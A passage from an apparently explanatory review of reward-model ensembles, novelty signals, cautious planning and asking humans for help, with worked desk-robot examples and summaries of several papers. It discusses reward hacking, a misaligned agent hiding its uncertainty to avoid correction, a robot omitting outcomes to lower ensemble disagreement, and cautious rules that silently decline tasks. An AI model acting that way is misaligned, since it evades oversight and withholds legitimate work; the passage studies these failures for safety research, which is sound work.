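| Weak | 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| Medium | between the two | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| Strong | 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The more cautious policies wrote replies closer to the reward models' training data, and the reward models disagreed more about those replies. The damage figure adds up the periods when the learned reward had grown more, relative to its starting value, than accuracy on the maths problems had. This figure rose with disagreement, as it should if disagreement is a useful warning signal.

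The evidence is thin, though. With only three settings, a random ordering would match perfectly one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues also measured distance before the second stage of training and disagreement during it, so the policies may have moved away from the data between the two measurements. And they measured distance from the average of the training examples, which is a poor guide to whether similar examples exist, because a reply can be close to the average without being close to any example.

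The damage figure is also flawed because it counts only the periods when the learned reward was ahead, and the learned reward was behind for most of training. The correlation over time between disagreement and damage would be the most useful number here, but the paper reports it only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest".

Sahoo and colleagues blame a loss of variety, arguing that the strong penalty makes the policy's output more uniform and that this exposes the reward models' weak spots. Their measurements give little support to this explanation. The three policies' outputs were almost equally random before the second stage, and the most cautious policy's output became slightly more random during it. The results still support a modest warning against treating either disagreement or a measure of novelty as a substitute for the other.

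### Prediction error as a second signal

Novelty can also be measured without comparing scores at all. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapt a technique that makes exploring agents seek out unfamiliar states. They take a single reward model, freeze it, and train a second network to predict its internal features for ordinary replies. If $T(x,y)$ is the vector of features for prompt $x$ and reply $y$, and $P(x,y)$ is the prediction, the novelty of the reply is

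$$\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

The prediction should be good for replies like those in training and poor for others. The predictor needs only prompts and a model to answer them, not human labels.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on a small language model's answers to school maths problems from GSM8K. They then had the same language model write 512 answers to each test problem and chose one by the reward model's score, by lowest novelty, or by a combination of the two. Two of the test sets were unlike the predictor's training data. MATH-500 has much harder maths, and BIG-Bench Hard has difficult reasoning tasks from outside maths. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct.

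| Test set | Reward model | Lowest novelty | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 512 was almost always wrong, and choosing the most typical answer worked far better. Some of the gain may come from formatting. In an example that Yu and colleagues discuss, the highest-scoring answer was long and wrong and ignored the required format, while the typical answer followed it.

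The choice of features affected accuracy. When the predictor had to match a random network's features instead of the reward model's, the best combination reached only 74.9% on GSM8K. More powerful predictors matched the features about twice as closely but gave slightly worse final accuracy, apparently because they could also reproduce the features of unusual answers.

These results show that prediction error can rank answers to unfamiliar prompts, but not that it can recognise an unfamiliar prompt. The method only compared answers to the same prompt, so any novelty in the prompt that affected all 512 answers equally would not have changed which answer it chose. A test for unfamiliar goals would have to compare typical prediction errors between prompts, for instance between those in GSM8K and those in BIG-Bench Hard.

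Yu and colleagues consider ensembles too computationally demanding and did not compare their method with one, so it is unknown whether it catches unfamiliar inputs on which an ensemble agrees. It has a reasonable chance of catching some. For example, a summary twice as long as any in the training data would probably have unusual features, even if five reward models all gave it high scores. The lists would be harder to catch because one in twelve replies in the human data already had that format. No single list would look new, and only the proportion of lists across many replies would be suspicious.

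Both signals could fail in CoinRun. If a reward model learned only to reward reaching the right-hand end, its features may not represent the coin. Moving the coin would then change neither the features nor the prediction, and the novelty would stay low. A random network is more likely to retain some information about the coin, but it would also retain information about everything else in the image, and it performed worse in the language experiments.

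Prediction error would also raise false alarms that an ensemble might avoid. For example, motion blur would trigger a false alarm, but reward models that all cope with blur would still agree. A fair comparison would train both the ensemble and the predictor without some topics, set both thresholds to the same false-alarm rate on familiar prompts, and count how many of the ensemble's unanimous mistakes the predictor flags.

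## What the agent should do when a goal is flagged

When a goal is flagged, the agent can act on a combination of the ensemble members' scores, ask a person, or decline the goal. The same scores can therefore lead to different behaviour, depending on which response the agent uses.

Suppose an office robot is told to "clear the desk". In training, the desks held only rubbish, but this one holds empty cups and a pile of handwritten notes. Four ensemble members score the outcomes relative to leaving the desk as it is. Members 1 to 3 learned to reward an empty desk, while member 4 learned to reward removing rubbish and gives a low score to losing the notes.

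| Outcome | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw everything away | 10, 10, 10, −8 | 5.5 | −8 | 1.6 |
| Throw away the cups and stack the notes | 5, 5, 4, 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Throw away only the cups | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Leave the desk as it is | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the mean score throws the notes away, because three members' high scores for doing so outweigh the fourth's low score. A robot that maximises the lowest score removes only the cups. If the robot maximises the mean minus half the standard deviation, it stacks the notes. If it subtracted the whole standard deviation, stacking would score 2.8 and the robot would again remove only the cups. Declining the task protects the notes but leaves the cups, even though every member scores removing them higher than leaving them.

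If a person is available, asking them does better than any of these. If the person says that the notes are rubbish, the robot can throw everything away and score 10. If the person says they aren't, it can remove the cups and score 3. If each member is equally likely to be right, the average score is 8.25, which is 2.75 more than from maximising the mean and 5.25 more than from maximising the lowest score. Asking is worthwhile if the gain outweighs the trouble of asking.

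The cautious rules are sometimes useless. If the desk held only notes and member 4 gave −1 to stacking them, a robot that maximised the lowest score would leave the desk alone, in effect declining the task without telling anyone why. Larger ensembles make this more likely. If each member independently has a 5% chance of giving a good outcome a very low score, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with four members and 64% with 20. Caution also gives no protection against a shared error. If member 4 had learned the same thing as the others, the robot would throw the notes away under every rule in the table.

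### Planning against the worst sampled rewards

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, use a rule between the mean and the lowest score. They call it $k$-of-$N$, and it works as follows:

1. Train a large ensemble of reward models on the familiar task.
2. Draw $N$ of the models at random and compute how well the current policy does under each.
3. Keep the $k$ models under which the policy does worst, and average their rewards.
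4. Compute how much better each action would have done than the current policy under this average, and add any gain to a running total for that action.
5. Make each action's probability proportional to its total, and return to step 2.

The procedure resembles a game in which an opponent draws $N$ reward models and evaluates the policy on the worst $k$. If $k=N$, the opponent has no choice and the policy maximises the mean. A smaller ratio of $k$ to $N$ makes the policy more cautious. As $N$ grows, the result approaches the average over the worst fraction $k/N$ of the reward models.

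In the desk example, the robot throws everything away under 2-of-2. Under 1-of-2, it draws two members with replacement and uses the lower score. That score averages 2.1 for throwing everything away, 3.4 for stacking the notes and 3 for removing only the cups, so the robot stacks the notes. Under 1-of-10, the averages are −7.0, 2.1 and 3, in the same order, so it removes only the cups.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues first tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. The agent earned a reward of 1 for naming the digit and 0 for a wrong answer, but it could choose an eleventh action, "ask for help", which always earned 0.25. After training 2,000 reward models on digits, they showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters, without further rewards.

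The most cautious version, 1-of-20, asked for help on fewer than 2% of new digits. When it planned for one unfamiliar picture at a time, it asked for help on 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters. That was 46 and 69 times as often, respectively, as an agent that maximised the predicted reward. The letters it didn't ask about tended to look like digits, such as "o" and "s".

The agent was much less cautious when it planned for all the clothing pictures together, and 1-of-20 asked for help on only 29% of them. The opponent has to pick reward models that are bad for the policy across the whole set, and a model that predicts low rewards for boots may predict high rewards for shirts. An agent should therefore plan for a flagged goal separately.

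The next task had no help action. Naming digit $a$ correctly gave a reward of $a+1$, and naming it wrongly gave a penalty of $(a+2)/9$, so guessing a low digit risked less. When shown unfamiliar clothing, the more cautious versions chose lower digits on average, although nobody had told them that low digits were safer. In a third task, an extra input showed whether help was available. The cautious versions asked for help far more often than the others when it was available, and never when it wasn't.

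The last task was a driving game. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, and the penalty for hitting one was twice the car's speed. In the test, obstacles also appeared on the road. Policies that maximised the mean almost always drove at full speed, while the cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the reward models had extended the penalty for hitting roadside obstacles to those on the road, which was enough to make the cautious policies slow down.

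This last result is encouraging because the reward models differed only in their random initialization and the order of their training data. But the method works only if at least one model learns the relevant alternative.

The agent also has to learn which actions are safe. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained on only 1% of the digits, lowering $k$ did not make the agent ask for help more often, because the reward models had not seen enough data to agree that asking for help always gave a small reward. With 10% of the digits, the link between a lower $k$ and asking for help was stronger than with all the digits.

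The stated goal never changed in these tests. The implementation stores a separate entry for every state, evaluates policies exactly, and assumes that only the reward is uncertain, not the effects of actions. It would need approximations to work in a large environment.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) infers alternative rewards instead of training an ensemble. The agent treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the environment the designer had in mind.

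Let $\tilde w$ be the weights in the written reward, $w^*$ the weights the designer intended, and $\phi(\xi)$ the features of a trajectory $\xi$, such as the number of steps on grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto \exp\!\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\big]\Big),$$

where the average is over the trajectories of an agent that follows $\tilde w$ in the training environment $\tilde M$. A designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour there that the designer would want, and $\beta$ sets how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over the intended weights.

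*Inverse Reward Design* tested planning under an uncertain reward in Lavaland, a grid in which a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map contained no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, and the inferred distribution over reward weights leaves that weight open. In test maps with 5% lava, a robot that followed the written reward literally often drove through the lava. A robot that sampled several sets of weights and planned for the worst of them usually went round it. This worked even when the robot had no label for lava and had to rely on 50 raw measurements of each square. It worked less well when the written reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

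One advantage of the method over a trained ensemble is that it doesn't favour rewards that a network would find easier to learn. A reward that penalises lava is as probable as one that ignores it, unless the prior favours one of them. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues need a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and they have to solve planning problems during the inference. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up in which the designer answers questions about candidate rewards, requires only a prior over true rewards and a feasible way to approximate the updated distribution.

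Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect that the robot will need to ask the designer questions in such cases.

### Choosing a safe reference point

Cautious rules depend on where each member's zero lies. In the desk example, zero means leaving the desk as it is. Suppose engineers instead set zero at throwing everything away, by subtracting each member's score for that outcome from all of that member's scores. Throwing everything away now scores 0 with all four members, while the lowest score is −6 for stacking the notes and −7 for removing only the cups. Each member still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but a robot that maximises the lowest score now throws everything away, including the notes. Maximising the mean would give the same choice with either zero.

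Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points in Lavaland: the starting state, the average features of the robot's behaviour in training, and one that reflected how much reward was available overall. Using the starting state makes the robot stay put when it is very uncertain. The training average worked best, probably because the robot could usually find a route similar to those in training. The researchers expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

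They also found that taking the worst weights separately at each step made the robot much more robust than taking one worst set for the whole route. With a single set, one sample has to give low reward to every kind of terrain at once. Planning for a whole set of clothing pictures weakened caution for a similar reason.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim of such planning as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the sampled weights. The reference point always looks safe by this measure because its reward doesn't vary at all. But stopping is not safe for a car on a motorway, or for a feeding robot with a spoon in a patient's mouth. Engineers have to choose the reference point from what they know about the environment, since the members' disagreement can't show whether it is safe.

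### Using answers to reweight the members

A question helps resolve a flag if the members predict different answers. The office robot could show a person two pictures, one of an empty desk and one of a desk with only the cups removed. Members 1 to 3 predict that the person will prefer the empty desk, and member 4 predicts the opposite. Asking whether to remove the cups would not help, because all four members predict the same answer.

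The answer can then change how much each member counts. HyRe, a method that Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, developed for adapting reward models to particular users, gives member $k$ the weight

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}},$$

where $L_k$ is the number of answers that the member predicted wrongly.

Suppose the person prefers the desk with the notes still on it. Members 1 to 3 each have one error, so each one's weight falls to 0.17 and member 4's rises to 0.48. The weighted mean is now 1.4 for throwing everything away, 3.4 for stacking the notes and 3 for removing only the cups, so the robot stacks the notes. If a second answer also favours member 4, its weight rises to 0.71 and the robot removes only the cups. Changing the weights gradually protects against a mistaken answer. A loss without an upper limit could almost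 eliminate a good member after a single error. Lee and colleagues found that such a loss made HyRe less accurate.

HyRe uses an ensemble of 100 small scoring heads on one language model. With five labelled preference pairs for each target set of preferences, it outperformed the best earlier reward models at both the two-billion and eight-billion parameter sizes on RewardBench, a collection of 27 preference data sets. It also improved accuracy by 20% across 32 personalisation tasks. The table gives RewardBench results for two reward models, each with two billion parameters.

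| Version | GRM-Gemma-2B | GRM-Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 84.5% | 88.4% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 84.5% | 87.1% |
| Reweighted with 1 pair per data set | 85.3% | 86.5% |
| Reweighted with 5 pairs per data set | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Reweighted with 10 pairs per data set | 87.2% | 89.7% |
| Best head, chosen with hindsight | 90.0% | 93.1% |

With five pairs, both ensembles beat the original models, but the second did so by only 0.1 percentage points. A single pair made the second ensemble slightly worse. The best heads were still several points ahead, so a handful of answers doesn't reliably identify the right member out of 100.

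How the pairs to label were chosen made little difference, and even random choice gave consistent gains. Asking about random pairs may work less well for a flagged goal if most outcomes are like the cups, which every ensemble member agrees on.

Reweighting cannot supply an interpretation that no member has learned. ACE needed only one human choice in CoinRun because it had already produced both candidate rewards. On a test of harmlessness, reweighting raised an ensemble's accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, while a reward model trained specifically on harmlessness data reached 73.3%. The weights don't reveal this problem because they always add up to one. If every member gets three out of five answers wrong, the weights stay equal. An agent should therefore also check how many answers its best member predicted correctly. If that number is low, it should decline the goal or wait for engineers to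 retrain the ensemble.

### A guarantee for agents that ask for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that an agent can become nearly as safe as its mentor while asking less and less often, if certain assumptions hold. At each step $t$, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Let $\mu_t(x_t,y)$ be the probability that action $y$ avoids a catastrophe at that step. The agent's regret over $T$ steps is

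$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $y_t$ is what the agent did. This is the difference between their chances of getting through all $T$ steps without a catastrophe. The product makes the standard strict. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that no algorithm can succeed in general if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps. The worst-case regret then approaches 1, so the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action. A question about one section gives no information about the others, so the agent must guess in most of them.

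The guarantee therefore needs several assumptions:

- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the standard theory of online learning. For some classes, the inputs also have to be partly random, so that an adversary can't choose them exactly.
- What the mentor does for one input is nearly as safe for similar inputs. Formally, there is a constant $L$ such that

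$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

- The mentor is available whenever the agent asks. The guarantee is useful only if the mentor is almost always safe, since it compares the agent with the mentor.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy contradicts the mentor, much as HyRe reweights reward models. It asks for help at random with a small probability. It also asks when the mentor has not chosen the agent's intended action on any recorded input close enough to the current one. With these rules, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero as $T$ grows.

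This guarantee does not apply to a reward ensemble, because the algorithm queries based on distance and chance, not disagreement. The similarity assumption could also fail in CoinRun. If an agent's features omit the coin, the distance between two levels that require different actions can be zero, in which case no value of $L$ satisfies the inequality. Random queries are still a useful idea for an ensemble because they can expose errors that all its members share.

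### The cost of human attention

The guarantee also allows for many questions. If inputs have $n$ dimensions, the bound on the share of steps where the agent asks a question shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. Halving that bound takes 64 times as many steps with one dimension, and about 4.4 trillion times as many with ten. This is only an upper limit for one algorithm, and others may need far fewer questions. But the proof gives little reason to expect that an agent with complex inputs will soon stop needing human help.

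Asking a person about only the flagged goals can take much less time than asking about every goal. In the earlier example with a regret threshold of 0.10, 10,000 goals produced 526 flags, of which 80 were correct. If each question takes a minute, a person spends almost nine hours answering, or 6.6 minutes for each misunderstood goal found. Checking all 10,000 goals would take 167 hours and find 100 misunderstood goals, or 100 minutes for each.

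False alarms reduce the average value of asking a question. Suppose that asking about a correctly flagged goal always gains 2.75 points over maximising the mean, as in the desk example. With only 15% of flags correct and nothing gained from the others, the average gain is about 0.4 points. If asking reduces the reward by one point, it is worthwhile for the desk but not for flags in general. The agent should therefore estimate how much each question could gain before asking it, rather than ask about every flag.

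People may take a while to answer. Meanwhile, the office robot could remove the cups, because every ensemble member agrees on this and it doesn't affect what happens to the notes. Engineers can add each answer to the ensemble's training data so the robot doesn't have to ask again about the next desk with notes on it.

When nobody can answer, declining may reduce helpfulness only slightly. Plaut describes an experiment in which researchers told language-model agents that they could quit, and should do so if they couldn't rule out harm. Safety ratings rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness ratings fell by 0.03. The agents judged the risk themselves, so the result is evidence about the value of declining, not about ensembles.

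### Agents that do not cooperate

An agent with the wrong goal may have a reason to hide its uncertainty, since a person's answer could stop it from pursuing that goal. Plaut accepts that such an agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help, but replies that asking for help belongs in the training that aligns an agent and is not meant to catch a misaligned agent after deployment. If training left an agent uncertain about its true objective, the agent would have an incentive to ask, because the answer would help it achieve that objective.

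This reply is reasonable, but it assumes the training works. An agent like the standard CoinRun agent, which showed little sign of uncertainty when the coin was moved, has no incentive to ask what its goal is.

A separate reward ensemble partly avoids the problem because operators can compute the disagreement themselves and block the agent until someone has reviewed the goal. Operators should also choose the outcomes that the ensemble scores. If the robot chose them, it could omit the outcome where it throws the notes away, and the remaining outcomes would produce much less disagreement. Operators would still need to check that the robot then does what it proposed.

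An agent can also avoid informative situations without intending to deceive. If training subtracts a penalty whenever the ensemble members disagree, the agent gets more reward by staying away from desks with notes on them, even if a person could have resolved the disagreement with one answer. It never collects the examples that would resolve the uncertainty, so the members keep disagreeing. The penalty should therefore not apply to asking a question, or to safe observations that help to answer one. Engineers could also reward such observations, but they would have to limit the reward because the agent might start to seek out disagreement for its own sake.

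### Discounting uncertain rewards during training

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, from April 2026, uses uncertainty while the agent is learning instead of checking a goal before the agent acts. The agent scores action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$J(s,a)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{1+\lambda\big(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of five estimates of future reward, $\sigma_m$ is their standard deviation, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of ratings from three simulated annotators. The constants $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the discount. With $\lambda=5$, $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and both standard deviations equal to 1, an estimated value of 4 falls to 0.67.

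The experiments used grids with a goal that gave a reward of 10 and traps that gave a reward of 4 but counted as failures under the true objective. In the smallest grid, discounting with both kinds of uncertainty reduced visits to the trap from 16.2 to about zero. Discounting with only the disagreement between value estimates reduced them to 4, and discounting with only the annotators' disagreement reduced them to 9. Measuring both without discounting left 13.5 visits, so the agent had to act on the uncertainty to benefit from it.

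Part of this success was built into the test. One simulated annotator gave the trap a steady, moderately attractive rating and another rated it erratically, so their disagreement pointed to the trap. The reported figures are also inconsistent. For the largest grid, visits fall from 141 to 10 in one table and from about 4,290 to 274 in another, although both are reductions of about 93%. In the smallest grid, the discounting agent's observed return was 9.1 and its true return was −4.0, a difference of 13.1, but the paper gives the gap as 3.2. The negative true return also suggests that the agent often failed to reach the goal, even though it avoided the trap.

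Avoiding uncertainty kept the agent's rewards low until around episode 400 of 500, when its value estimates began to agree. The paper calls this a verification delay. In a task where the agent could learn only by visiting uncertain states, a stronger discount might prolong the delay indefinitely.

The formula also has a reference-point problem. If $\mu$ is −4 instead of 4, the same uncertainty raises the score to −0.67, so a harmful action scores higher when the estimates disagree more. The paper proves that uncertainty lowers the score only when the estimated value is positive.

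Discounting a doubtful reward and checking before acting address different failures. Discounting can stop an agent from learning to exploit the reward, and it adds no delay once the agent is in use. But it works only on situations that occur in training, and the agent may learn to keep disagreement low without doing what people want. Checking can help with a goal that nobody anticipated, provided that the agent can wait for an answer. If discounting had taught the office robot to avoid handwritten notes, the robot would leave them on every desk. A robot that checked first could ask the owner and throw away any notes that were rubbish.
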